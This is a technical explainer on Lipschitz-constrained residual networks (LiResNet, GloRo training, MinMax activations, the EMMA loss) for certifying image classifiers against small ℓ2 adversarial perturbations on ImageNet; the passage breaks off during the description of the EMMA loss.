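# Lipschitz residual networks for deterministic ℓ2 certification on ImageNet

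## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

A Lipschitz network is a neural network whose outputs can move only a limited distance when its input moves a given distance. Anyone who knows that limit can run the network once on an image and prove that no small change to the image would alter the predicted class. The technique addresses adversarial perturbations, which are changes, often too slight to see, that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. For years it worked only on small images. In 2023 a design called LiResNet extended it to full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three successors followed: CHORD LiResNet (2024), BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). All four use the same short mathematical argument, which predates them.

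Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, on several networks, they found a copy that looked almost the same but that the network misclassified. Researchers then proposed many defences, and attackers broke many of them. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defences accepted at one 2018 conference were found inadequate by other researchers soon after the acceptances came out. A defence that has survived the known attacks may still fail against the next one, so researchers want a proof of robustness.

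An image x is represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x contains every image within that distance of x. The proof must show that the network is locally robust at x, meaning that it predicts the same class everywhere in the ball. Much of the literature uses a small radius, ε = 36/255, or about 0.141. A perturbation of that length can change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by about two thirds of a step each.

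A deterministic guarantee holds for every perturbation in the ball. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, gives a probabilistic guarantee that has a small chance of being false, usually around 0.1 percent.

Two percentages describe a certified classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, which papers call VRA or CRA, is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the proof also succeeds at the stated radius. The proof alone would mean little because, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, it shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under an actual attack. Certified accuracy can be too low because the proof fails on some images that are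 robust.

### The certificate

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin between the predicted class j and any other class i is the difference between their logits, f_j(x) − f_i(x). The prediction can change only if a perturbation reduces one of these margins to zero, so certification depends on how fast a margin can fall as the input changes.

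A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Split the network into its last layer and everything before it. The earlier part turns the image into a list of features h(x). The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, with weights w_i for class i, plus a fixed offset. Let K be a number at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of h. The margin is

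f_j(x) − f_i(x) = (w_j − w_i) · h(x) + a fixed offset.

Now add a perturbation δ. The offset cancels, and the margin changes by (w_j − w_i) · (h(x + δ) − h(x)). An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the features move by at most K‖δ‖. Hence

|change in the margin| ≤ ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K · ‖δ‖ = K_ji · ‖δ‖.

Class i cannot overtake class j while K_ji · ‖δ‖ stays below the margin. The same has to hold for every rival class, so the certified radius is the smallest of the ratios:

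r(x) = minimum over all i ≠ j of (f_j(x) − f_i(x)) / K_ji.

Training fixes every K_ji. Certifying a new image therefore takes one forward pass, and then a subtraction and a division per class.

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this pairwise rule and a simpler one that needs only one Lipschitz constant, L, for the whole logit vector. If the logit vector moves by at most L‖δ‖, the difference between any two logits changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The √2 is the length of the vector with +1 at class j, −1 at class i and zeros elsewhere. The certified radius is then the smallest margin divided by √2 · L.

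The simpler √2 · L rule can certify a much smaller radius than the pairwise rule. Suppose the margin is 0.4, K = 1, ‖w_j − w_i‖ = 1.2, and the last layer's Lipschitz constant is 2, so L = 2. The pairwise rule then certifies a radius of 0.4/1.2 = 0.333, while the √2 · L rule certifies 0.4/2.83 = 0.141. The pairwise radius is never smaller, because ‖w_j − w_i‖ is at most √2 times the last layer's Lipschitz constant.

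The minimum has to run over all classes because a class other than the runner-up can give the smallest radius. Suppose a third class trails class j by 0.5, but its weights differ from j's by a vector of length 2. This class limits the radius to 0.25, while the runner-up alone would have allowed 0.333.

### The product bound

Certification requires a usable K. The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network can't be read directly from its weights, but an upper bound is easy to get. If one function stretches distances by at most k₁ and the next by at most k₂, applying both stretches them by at most k₁k₂, so multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives a bound for the whole network. For a linear layer with matrix W, the ℓ2 constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W and the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. A convolution is also linear, so it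 has a spectral norm too. ReLU, the common activation that sets negative values to zero, has constant 1. The product of the matrix norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for a network of linear layers and ReLUs, as Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) note in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*.

For ordinary networks, the product of the layer bounds is too large to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. Under the √2 · L rule, even a margin of 10 would then certify a radius of only about 0.000009, roughly 16,000 times smaller than the benchmark radius of 36/255. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) found a bound of 12 million for a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10,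 a dataset of 32×32 images in ten classes.

Some of that size reflects real steepness, but much of it is overestimation. The product equals the true constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has spectral norm 2 and the product bound is 4. Together, though, they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Leino and colleagues searched a standard network for Tiny-ImageNet (64×64 images, 200 classes) for the steepest slope they could find and got about 360, while the product bound was 22 million. The search could have missed the steepest point, so the true constant could be higher, but a poor search is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a small bound rules out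 adversarial examples, but a large one does not establish that they exist.

Ordinary training does not limit the product of the layers' spectral norms. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) shows that this product keeps growing after the gap between training and test error has levelled off. Part of this growth is harmless, because doubling all the logits doubles both the margins and the Lipschitz constant and leaves the certified radius unchanged. The same paper reports that the Lipschitz constant divided by the margin falls during training. But this ratio starts very high, and the usual loss function has no term to reduce it further, so training has to include the bound for the bound to be useful.

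One can also bound the slope only near the image in question. This local constant is never larger than the global one, but computing it afresh for each image takes time and memory, and Leino and colleagues prove that it offers no advantage in principle. Suppose local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε. Points with different labels must then lie more than 2ε apart, or the midpoint between two of them would need both labels. One can therefore build another classifier whose score at x is the distance from x to the nearest boundary between differently labelled points, divided by ε. Its slope is at most 1/ε everywhere, and this one global constant certifies the whole set. The theorem proves that such a function exists, but not that gradient descent will find it or that the product bound will be tight on it.

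### Power iteration

Putting the bound into training means computing spectral norms thousands of times, and a full singular value decomposition at each step would be too slow. Power iteration is the cheap substitute. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe it for any linear layer:

1. Start from a random vector u and scale it to length 1.
2. Apply the layer to get v = Wu. The length of v is the current estimate of ‖W‖.
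3. Apply the transpose to get Wᵀv, make that the new u, and return to the scaling.

Each round multiplies the component of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, starting from an equal mixture, the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. They approach the true norm from below, which matters for the certificate's soundness. For a convolution, steps 2 and 3 are an ordinary convolution and its transpose, so there is no need to write out the huge matrix that represents it.

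Weights change little between training steps, so reusing u from the previous step saves computation. Tsuzuku and colleagues then need only one round per step, which they estimate adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch. Leino and colleagues used five rounds for their main models. After training, they run the iteration to convergence once and store the result.

### Orthogonal layers and MinMax

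The alternative to measuring the norm is to build layers whose norm is known. An orthogonal layer has WᵀW = I, so it preserves the length of every vector, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². All its singular values are therefore 1, and a stack of such layers has a product bound of exactly 1 at any depth.

Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm would also give a bound of 1, but it fixes only the largest singular value, and the others may be far smaller. Signals along those directions shrink at every layer, which shrinks the margins while the bound stays at 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks with spectral norms of at most 1 whose output has slope 1 almost everywhere, the steepest that the constraint allows. It proves that each weight matrix in such a network can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing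 the function. Requiring orthogonal matrices therefore excludes none of these functions.

ReLU prevents this because setting a negative value to zero shortens the vector. Anil and colleagues prove that a network with norms limited to 1 that uses ReLU, or any other increasing function applied to each value separately, must be linear if it has slope 1 almost everywhere, so it cannot represent even the absolute value |x|.

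Their remedy is MinMax, which takes the activations in pairs and outputs the smaller and then the larger of each pair. (Anil and colleagues call it MaxMin, the two-element case of an activation they name GroupSort.) The same numbers come out, possibly in a different order, so the vector keeps its length. The absolute value function shows how this differs from ReLU. A first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, which has length |x|. Sorting gives (−|x|, |x|)/√2. A final layer with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2 then outputs |x|, and no step has a norm above 1. With ReLU in place of sorting and both final weights equal to 1/√2, the same construction gives |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

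Certified accuracy is much higher with MinMax than with ReLU. Leino and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network with each activation on CIFAR-10 and certified 58.4 percent of test images at 36/255 with MinMax, against 51.0 percent with the better of two ReLU versions. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 22.4 and 15.6 percent. Later Lipschitz networks, including LiResNet, have also used MinMax.

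### GloRo training

Leino and colleagues also supplied the training method from which LiResNet starts. They call it GloRo, for "globally robust". The idea is to give the classifier one more class, written ⊥, which stands for "not certified". Its score is

f_⊥(x) = maximum over all i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + ε · K_ji),

the highest score, relative to class j, that any rival could reach under a perturbation of length ε. If the predicted class still beats f_⊥, no rival can catch it inside the ball, and the prediction is certified. If f_⊥ wins, the network abstains. This is the pairwise certificate again in the form of an ordinary output. (Brau and colleagues write the extra score with √2 · L in place of K_ji, which is the looser version.)

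For example, if the correct class scores 2.0 and its closest rival scores 1.6, with K_ji = 4 and ε = 0.141, then f_⊥ = 1.6 + 4 × 0.141 = 2.164. This is above 2.0, so the image is correctly classified but not certified. In training, ⊥ is never the correct label, so an ordinary cross-entropy loss over all the classes, including ⊥, treats this image as a mistake. Gradient descent can correct it by widening the margin or lowering K_ji. Since K_ji is a product of spectral norms that power iteration has just computed, the gradient reaches every layer's weights. Leino and colleagues got somewhat better results from a variant that adds the usual classification loss to a penalty for the difference between the network's output probabilities with and without ⊥.

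On the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the bound from 12 million to 15.8. The bound does not need to be 1, because certification depends only on the ratio of margin to bound. Certifying the full test set of 10,000 images took 0.4 seconds.

GloRo's name comes from a property of the network with its abstentions included. If two images lie within ε of each other and GloRo certifies both at radius ε/2, their midpoint lies in both balls and must get the same prediction as each image, so the two predictions agree. Bands of abstention (⊥) at least ε wide therefore separate the classes everywhere in input space, not just near the test images.

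GloRo closely resembles the earlier Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues, which adds √2 · ε · L to the logit of every wrong class during training. GloRo's loss instead acts only on the nearest decision boundary. Leino and colleagues report 58.4 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for GloRo and 38.1 percent for the older method. They took many of the figures in that comparison from other papers and call them ballpark, since networks and data preparation differ. The choice of which wrong classes the loss acts on mattered again on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

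### Regularizing the bound or fixing each layer

Designers therefore had two ways to control the Lipschitz constant. GloRo leaves the weights free and uses a loss that penalizes a large bound, so training determines the constant. The other approach fixes every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 by construction. The program stores an unconstrained matrix and converts it into an orthogonal one before each use. Anil and colleagues do this with Björck's iteration, which in its simplest form repeats W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each round moves each singular value separately towards 1. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. They ran two or three rounds per forward pass in training, and fifteen or more at the end to enforce the constraint tightly.

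Making the layers orthogonal removes the slack that unequal singular values leave in the product bound, but it adds computation. The conversion to orthogonal weights is part of the network, so training has to differentiate through it in every layer at every step. Convolutions require even more computation. Several constructions move the convolution into the frequency domain, where it becomes a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, and orthogonalize all of those matrices. A 32×32 feature map has 1,024 frequencies, and a 224×224 one has 50,176.

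GloRo needs only a few extra vectors per layer. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) chose it for that reason when they introduced LiResNet in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. They report that it also gave better certified accuracy than orthogonal layers in their experiments. Follow-up work has since returned to orthogonal layers.

### The position before 2023

Most of the field was then working with small convolutional networks on small images. Hu and colleagues collected the best published results on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 for comparison with their own:

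| Method | How it controls the Lipschitz constant | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | orthogonal convolutions | 2 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Cayley | orthogonal convolutions | 3 | 75.3 | 59.2 |
| GloRo | regularized global bound | 2 | 77.0 | 60.0 |
| Local-Lip Net | local bound around each image | 2 | 77.4 | 60.7 |
| SOC | orthogonal convolutions | 27 | 76.4 | 63.0 |
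| CPL | residual layers with constant 1 | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| SLL | residual layers with constant 1 | 236 | 73.3 | 65.8 |

GloRo's entry is higher than the 58.4 percent in the 2021 paper. SLL has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest networks, but its certified accuracy is only five to eight points higher. Hu and colleagues plot certified accuracy against depth for convolutional networks with BCOP, SOC and Cayley layers on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, and it declines past a certain depth. Results were much weaker with more classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet the best of the earlier methods certified 23.4 percent.

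The obstacle to training these networks on ImageNet was hardware, not theory. Hu and colleagues report that networks with orthogonal convolutions "do not easily fit into memory" at ImageNet's usual input size of 224×224 pixels, and that local bounds take too much time and memory to compute. They could not train any of the rival methods to convergence on ImageNet, and they knew of no earlier deterministic certified accuracy results for it.

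## The linear residual block and the LiResNet architecture

Residual networks (ResNets) are the standard way to make an image classifier deep. Each block computes x + g(x), where x is the block's input and g is a small subnetwork called the branch, usually two or more convolutions with an activation between them. A skip connection carries x forward unchanged. Gradients flow back along these connections without fading, so training works at depths where a plain stack of layers fails.

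Most Lipschitz networks had no skip connections. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) describes the typical one as a shallow chain of orthogonal layers and sorting activations. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021), which introduced Cayley layers, reports that attempts to improve certified accuracy with ResNets failed. One obstacle is that the simple Lipschitz bound for a residual block is often far too large.

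### Why the usual bound is loose

Take two inputs that differ by a vector d, and let Δ be the difference between the branch's outputs on them. The block's outputs then differ by d + Δ. If K_g is a Lipschitz bound for the branch, Δ is at most K_g times as long as d, and the triangle inequality gives

‖d + Δ‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + ‖Δ‖ ≤ (1 + K_g) · ‖d‖.

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) derives this bound and multiplies it over the blocks to bound a whole residual network. This bound is still standard, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same formula. The product grows quickly with depth. If each branch has Lipschitz constant 1, every block doubles the bound, so 12 blocks give a bound of 4,096. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) points out this doubling, excludes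 skip connections from its analysis, and leaves controlling them to future work.

The squared length of the sum shows where the bound goes wrong:

‖d + Δ‖² = ‖d‖² + 2 d·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

The factor 1 + K_g is tight only if the branch stretches some input change d by its full K_g and the resulting output change Δ points in the same direction as d. If Δ is perpendicular to d, the factor is at most √(1 + K_g²). If Δ points the opposite way, the block shrinks the change. K_g limits the size of Δ but not its direction, so the bound must always allow for the worst direction.

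Suppose the branch rotates its input by 90 degrees and halves it. Then K_g = 0.5, and the bound per block is 1.5. But Δ is always perpendicular to d, so the block lengthens every vector by exactly √1.25, or about 1.118. The gap widens with depth:

| Blocks | Bound from 1 + K_g | True constant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.4 | 1.95 |
| 12 | 130 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 1,478 | 7.5 |
| 36 | 2.2 million | 55.5 |

With 12 blocks, the bound is 34 times the true Lipschitz constant. It reduces an image's certified radius to 0.004 when the true constant would give 0.141, the benchmark radius.

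The loose bound also harms training. GloRo training penalizes the computed bound because the true Lipschitz constant is unknown. To lower the computed bound for 12 blocks to 3.8, training would have to shrink each branch from K_g = 0.5 to K_g = 0.118, less than a quarter of its original strength, even though the network's true constant was already at most 3.8. Shrinking the branches limits what the network can learn, so the loose bound reduces capacity as well as certified radius.

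### Keeping the nonlinear branch

Several groups looked for a better bound, or a better-behaved block, that would leave an activation inside the branch.

The paraunitary paper takes a weighted average of the skip path and the branch, with weights α and 1 − α. If both paths have Lipschitz constant at most 1, so does the average for any α between 0 and 1, and the network can learn α. The bound no longer grows, but it is still loose. With α = ½ and a branch that rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the block shortens every vector to 0.707 of its length. After 12 such blocks, the signal is 64 times smaller, but the bound is still 1.

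A tighter formula exists for a branch with one hidden layer. Write the branch as G·φ(Wx), where W and G are matrices and φ is the activation. For ReLU, *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) proves the bound

‖I + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The trick is to split ReLU into a linear part with slope ½ and a remainder whose slope is always −½ or +½. The linear part joins the skip connection, where the formula takes its direction into account, and only the remainder gets the pessimistic treatment. If the branch applies ReLU and then the halved rotation, this gives 1.281 per block instead of 1.5. That happens to be the true constant of the block, because the block reaches it whenever ReLU passes one coordinate and blocks the other. Over 12 blocks the bound is about 19 instead of 130.

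The formula requires an activation that acts on each value separately, and MinMax does not. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) covers residual networks with MinMax and related activations, but computing its bound requires solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* that existing solvers for such programs do not scale well to deep learning on large datasets.

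Their own approach is to design the branch so that the whole block has constant 1. The simplest block of this family is the convex potential layer, or CPL:

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The residual branch multiplies its input by Wᵀ, applies ReLU, and multiplies by W, and the block subtracts the result, scaled by 2/‖W‖², from the input. ReLU has slope 0 or 1 for each hidden unit, so the block's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²) · W D Wᵀ, where D is diagonal with zeros and ones. The matrix W D Wᵀ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and the block is 1-Lipschitz. The SLL layer of Araujo and colleagues replaces ‖W‖² with a separate scale for each hidden unit, computed from the entries of WᵀW. This scaling is less conservative and needs no power iteration.

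CPL and SLL were the strongest methods on CIFAR-10 before LiResNet, so a nonlinear branch is workable, but it limits the choice of activation. The proof behind both layers covers ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, and Araujo and colleagues state that it does not extend to sorting activations such as MinMax.

### Making the branch linear

Hu and colleagues instead took the activation out of the branch. Their linear residual block, which gives the Linear ResNet or LiResNet its name, adds a single convolution to its input and applies MinMax afterwards:

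x → MinMax(x + Conv(x)).

Without its offset, the convolution is a matrix A. Then x + Ax = (I + A)x, so the skip connection and the branch form one linear map with spectral norm ‖I + A‖. Power iteration estimates this norm. Each round computes v = u + Conv(u), then v + Convᵀ(v), and rescales the result to length 1. Because the iteration acts on the sum, the estimate reflects the angle between the outputs of the skip path and the branch. For the halved rotation it is 1.118, whereas adding the norms of the two paths gives 1.5.

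Applying MinMax after the sum keeps the block's Lipschitz constant at exactly ‖I + A‖, because MinMax never lengthens a change in its input and preserves the length of any change too small to alter the order within a pair. Placing it between two convolutions inside a branch would make the sum nonlinear again, and the block's Jacobian would then depend on which pairs MinMax had swapped. With n pairs there are up to 2ⁿ such patterns, so a single power iteration cannot cover them all.

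The network's Lipschitz bound is still somewhat loose across blocks because it is the product of the blocks' bounds. An overestimate of 5 percent per block compounds to a factor of 1.8 over 12 blocks and 5.8 over 36.

### Is it only a convolution?

A linear residual block is equivalent to a convolution with the same kernel size followed by an activation, because adding the input to a convolution's output is the same as adding 1 to the kernel's central weight from each channel to itself. The reverse also holds when the convolution has equal numbers of input and output channels. A LiResNet backbone can therefore represent exactly the same functions as a plain stack of convolutions and MinMax activations.

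The difference comes from the weights at the start of training. A plain convolution starts with small random weights, and a large square matrix of independent random numbers stretches a typical vector only about half as much as the vector it stretches most. The bound depends on this maximum stretch, while the margins depend on how much typical vectors are stretched. Typical signals therefore fall behind the bound by a factor of about 4,000 over 12 such layers and about 260,000 over 18. Nearly every training image then looks impossible to certify, and the loss provides little guidance.

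A linear residual block I + A with small random weights A starts close to the identity. If ‖A‖ = 0.1, every singular value of I + A lies between 0.9 and 1.1. After 12 such blocks, the Lipschitz bound is at most about 3.1, and a typical vector keeps roughly its original length. The network therefore starts nearly orthogonal without any procedure to enforce orthogonality, and training can move it as far from orthogonal as fitting the data requires.

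Most of the benefit of the skip connection comes from good initialization. Since I + A differs from A by a constant, the gradient with respect to A is the same as the gradient with respect to the combined kernel, so a plain convolution that started from I + A with the same optimizer would follow the same path. This equivalence breaks under weight decay, which pulls a linear residual block towards the identity and a plain convolution towards zero, or when the branch has a scaling factor, which changes the size of the steps. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up that produced CHORD LiResNet, extended the linear residual block to fully connected layers, where it computes (W + I)x.

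An ordinary residual block can compute a nonlinear correction and add it to an unchanged copy of its input x. The linear block loses this ability, and because LiResNet applies MinMax to every sum, no path carries x unchanged through the whole backbone.

A wider network can reproduce the ordinary block. One layer copies x into spare channels and computes W₁x beside it, with large offsets on the copied channels so that MinMax never swaps them. The next layer adds W₂ times the activated part to the copy. The two layers have norms √(1 + ‖W₁‖²) and √(1 + ‖W₂‖²), so their product is at least 1 + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖, the old bound for the ordinary block. This construction needs extra width and does not tighten the bound, so linear blocks help only if training finds a different kind of solution.

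Nonlinear residual branches have the better theoretical guarantee. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that residual networks of the same general type as CPL, with enough width and depth, can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired on any bounded closed region. A fixed width is enough if the blocks are separated by norm-limited linear maps. The theorem does not cover LiResNet's linear blocks, and it does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

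### An ImageNet image in LiResNet

LiResNet consists of a stem, a backbone, a neck and a head. For ImageNet, the input is an image of 224×224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.

The stem is a single convolution that cuts the image into patches of 14×14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of channel values, so a 224×224 image becomes a 16×16 map. Each patch holds 14×14×3 = 588 numbers, and the stem multiplies every patch by the same matrix. Because the patches do not overlap, the spectral norm of the stem equals the spectral norm of that matrix. If they overlapped, a change to one pixel would affect several positions in the map, and the norm could be larger.

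The stem also reduces the compute that the rest of the network needs. Its output map has 256 positions, compared with the image's 50,176, so each later convolution, and each round of power iteration on it, takes 1/196 of the compute it would at full resolution with the same number of channels. With 512 channels, the width that the CHORD follow-up uses, the map holds 131,072 numbers, 13 percent fewer than the image, so the stem moves most of the spatial detail into the channels.

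The backbone is a stack of linear residual blocks that all have the same number of channels and work at the same 16×16 resolution, unlike a conventional ResNet, which shrinks the feature map and adds channels in stages. Because the shape is constant, x and Conv(x) always match in size, so every skip connection can be an identity.

Conventional ResNets keep their signals at a steady scale with batch normalization, which divides each channel by its standard deviation over a batch of images. A channel that varies little then gets a large multiplier, which can raise the Lipschitz bound. LiResNet instead multiplies the output of each convolution by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, and gives each channel a learned multiplier. Both operations are linear, so they fit into the linear map and need no separate nonlinear bound.

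The square root in the 1/√L factor suits branches whose output is roughly perpendicular to their input, as is the case for random branches in high dimensions. If each convolution preserves length, a block without the factor doubles the squared length of such a vector, so 12 blocks make it 64 times longer. With the factor, each block multiplies the squared length by 1 + 1/L, so the vector grows by less than √e, about 1.65 times, at any depth. In the worst case, where every branch output lines up with its input, each block multiplies the length itself by 1 + 1/√L, and the vector becomes 21 times longer after 12 blocks and 257 times longer after 36. The 1/√L factor therefore gives training a sensible starting scale, but the penalty on the computed bound is still needed to limit worst-case growth.

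The neck consists of two layers that turn the 16×16 map into a single feature vector h(x), from which the last layer computes the logits. The head is that last layer, with each class's weight vector w_i scaled to length 1. Without the scaling, increasing the length of w_i could raise the logits for class i, but it would also raise ‖w_j − w_i‖ for every other class j. With the scaling, this distance is at most 2, and it is √2 when the two weight vectors are perpendicular. Araujo and colleagues, who use the same normalization for CIFAR-100, report that it improves certified accuracy when there are many classes.

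For a LiResNet with 12 blocks, K is the product of 15 spectral norms: one for the stem, 12 for the backbone and two for the neck. The pairwise certificate still uses K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K.

### Block type, depth and width in experiments

LiResNet's published results also depend on its EMMA loss, which raises the score of every wrong class during training. Isolating the architecture's contribution therefore requires an experiment that changes only the block. Hu and colleagues compared plain convolutional networks, networks with ordinary residual blocks, and networks with linear residual blocks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each at 6, 12 and 18 blocks. The linear residual networks reached the highest certified accuracy, and some of the plain networks failed to converge.

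The plain control network can represent the same functions as a linear residual network and has an equally tight bound for each layer, so its failures must come from training. This fits the argument about initialization, though the experiment does not isolate initialization as the cause. The other control, an ordinary residual network, has skip connections but a loose bound. Its lower accuracy shows that skip connections alone are not enough for certification, but does not show how well a nonlinear branch would perform with a tight bound.

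Hu and colleagues also tried replacing LiResNet's linear blocks with SLL layers, which are nonlinear and have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction. The resulting network reached 59.5 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. LiResNet's best published figure from 2023 is 70.0 percent, but generated training images contributed to it, so the difference of 10.5 points may overstate the effect of the block. SLL had a published score of 65.8 percent in its designers' own network, which suggests that the layer needs a different architecture or different training settings to do well.

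The 65.8 percent figure is in doubt because Araujo and colleagues reported, in a notice added to their paper in October 2023, that an implementation issue had made its original numerical results inaccurate. They thank Kai Hu, the first author of the LiResNet paper, for alerting them to an issue in the code.

Later evidence makes it less likely that SLL layers are weak in general. Hu, Leino and colleagues compared several kinds of fully connected layer behind the same convolutional backbone, with the same data and settings. On CIFAR-10, the network certified 77.0 percent with GloRo-penalized layers and 75.6 percent with SLL layers. On CIFAR-100, SLL layers did better, with 48.9 percent against 48.2 percent. These differences are small compared with the effect of swapping layers in the backbone, so either the type of layer seems to matter much more in the convolutional part, or the swapped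 network was poorly tuned.

Hu and colleagues extended the LiResNet backbone to 36 blocks and, in a separate series of experiments, varied its width. The follow-up paper reports diminishing returns beyond about a dozen blocks and about 512 channels. At that size, the network still could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training images, something conventional networks do easily. Lipschitz networks of this kind are therefore limited by how well they can fit the data.

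Hu, Leino and colleagues suspect that any looseness in the bounds for single blocks compounds with depth when the bounds are multiplied, so that a very deep network ends up over-regularized. This hypothesis accounts for only part of the pattern. Width has diminishing returns too, even though widening a block adds no factor to the product. The team also found that adding eight fully connected layers behind the backbone raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0 to 73.4 percent, although these layers lengthen the product just as extra blocks would. Repeating the same kind of block may be as much of a problem as the number of factors.

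SLL's results suggest that nonlinear blocks may behave differently with depth. Araujo and colleagues trained networks with 20, 30, 90 and 120 convolutional SLL layers, which reached certified accuracies of 62.6, 64.3, 65.0 and 65.8 percent on CIFAR-10. The deeper networks were also mostly wider and had more or larger fully connected layers, and the parameter count grew from 41 to 236 million, so depth alone did not produce the gain. The notice about the original results also applies to this series.

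Attention has no Lipschitz bound, so the follow-up also tested a substitute for it in the backbone, using linear layers that mix all positions of the feature map. These layers changed certified accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.3 points.

Nobody compared plain, ordinary residual and linear residual blocks on ImageNet. The case for using the linear block there rests on results from 32×32 images with at most 100 classes, and on the fact that a network built from it could be trained at 224×224. CHORD LiResNet kept the 12-block convolutional backbone, while *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) dropped convolutions.

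## Loss functions that enlarge the margin over every other class

A tight Lipschitz bound helps only if the loss function uses it well. Hu, Zou and colleagues, who designed LiResNet, changed the GloRo loss so that each update acts on every wrong class instead of mainly on one.

The loss they replaced is the better of the two GloRo losses. Leino and colleagues define it as

loss = CE(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x)).

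The first term is cross-entropy, with y the correct class. In the second, f̄ is the network with the extra "not certified" class ⊥, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. λ sets the weight given to robustness. The loss, GloRo TRADES, is named after TRADES, an earlier training method that searches for adversarial perturbations. TRADES underestimates the error under attack because its search can miss perturbations, while GloRo TRADES overestimates it because ⊥ also scores highest on some images that are robust.

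The second term accounts for robustness only through the score of ⊥, which is a maximum over the rival classes. The gradient of a maximum passes only through its largest entry. Suppose that two rivals could reach scores of 2.10 and 2.09 under a perturbation of length ε. The loss uses the worst-case score for the first rival but the ordinary logit for the second, until the second becomes the maximum.

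Hu, Zou and colleagues measured how often an image's nearest rival class changes from one epoch (a pass through the training images) to the next. Early in training, it changed for more than 30 percent of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for about 10 percent in CIFAR-10, which has ten. For these images, training increases the margin over one rival in one epoch and over another in the next. All classes share the same features, so an update that lowers one rival's logit may raise another's. Each ImageNet image has 999 rivals, so its nearest rival could change even more often.

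GloRo TRADES has another weakness on misclassified images. It measures robustness from the class the network predicts, assuming the prediction is correct. When the prediction is wrong, the second term of the loss pushes it to be more robust, and the first term must counteract this.

### The EMMA loss

EMMA, short for Efficient Margin Maximization, measures every margin from the correct class y and raises the logits of all the wrong classes at once. For each wrong class i, it does the following:

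1. Compute κ_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi, where K_yi bounds how fast the margin between y and i can change.
2. Clip κ_i to between 0 and ε.
3. Add κ_i · K_yi to the logit f_i.

Ordinary cross-entropy on the changed logits then gives the loss:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / (exp(f_y) + Σ exp(f_i + κ_i · K_yi)) ], with the sum over all i ≠ y.

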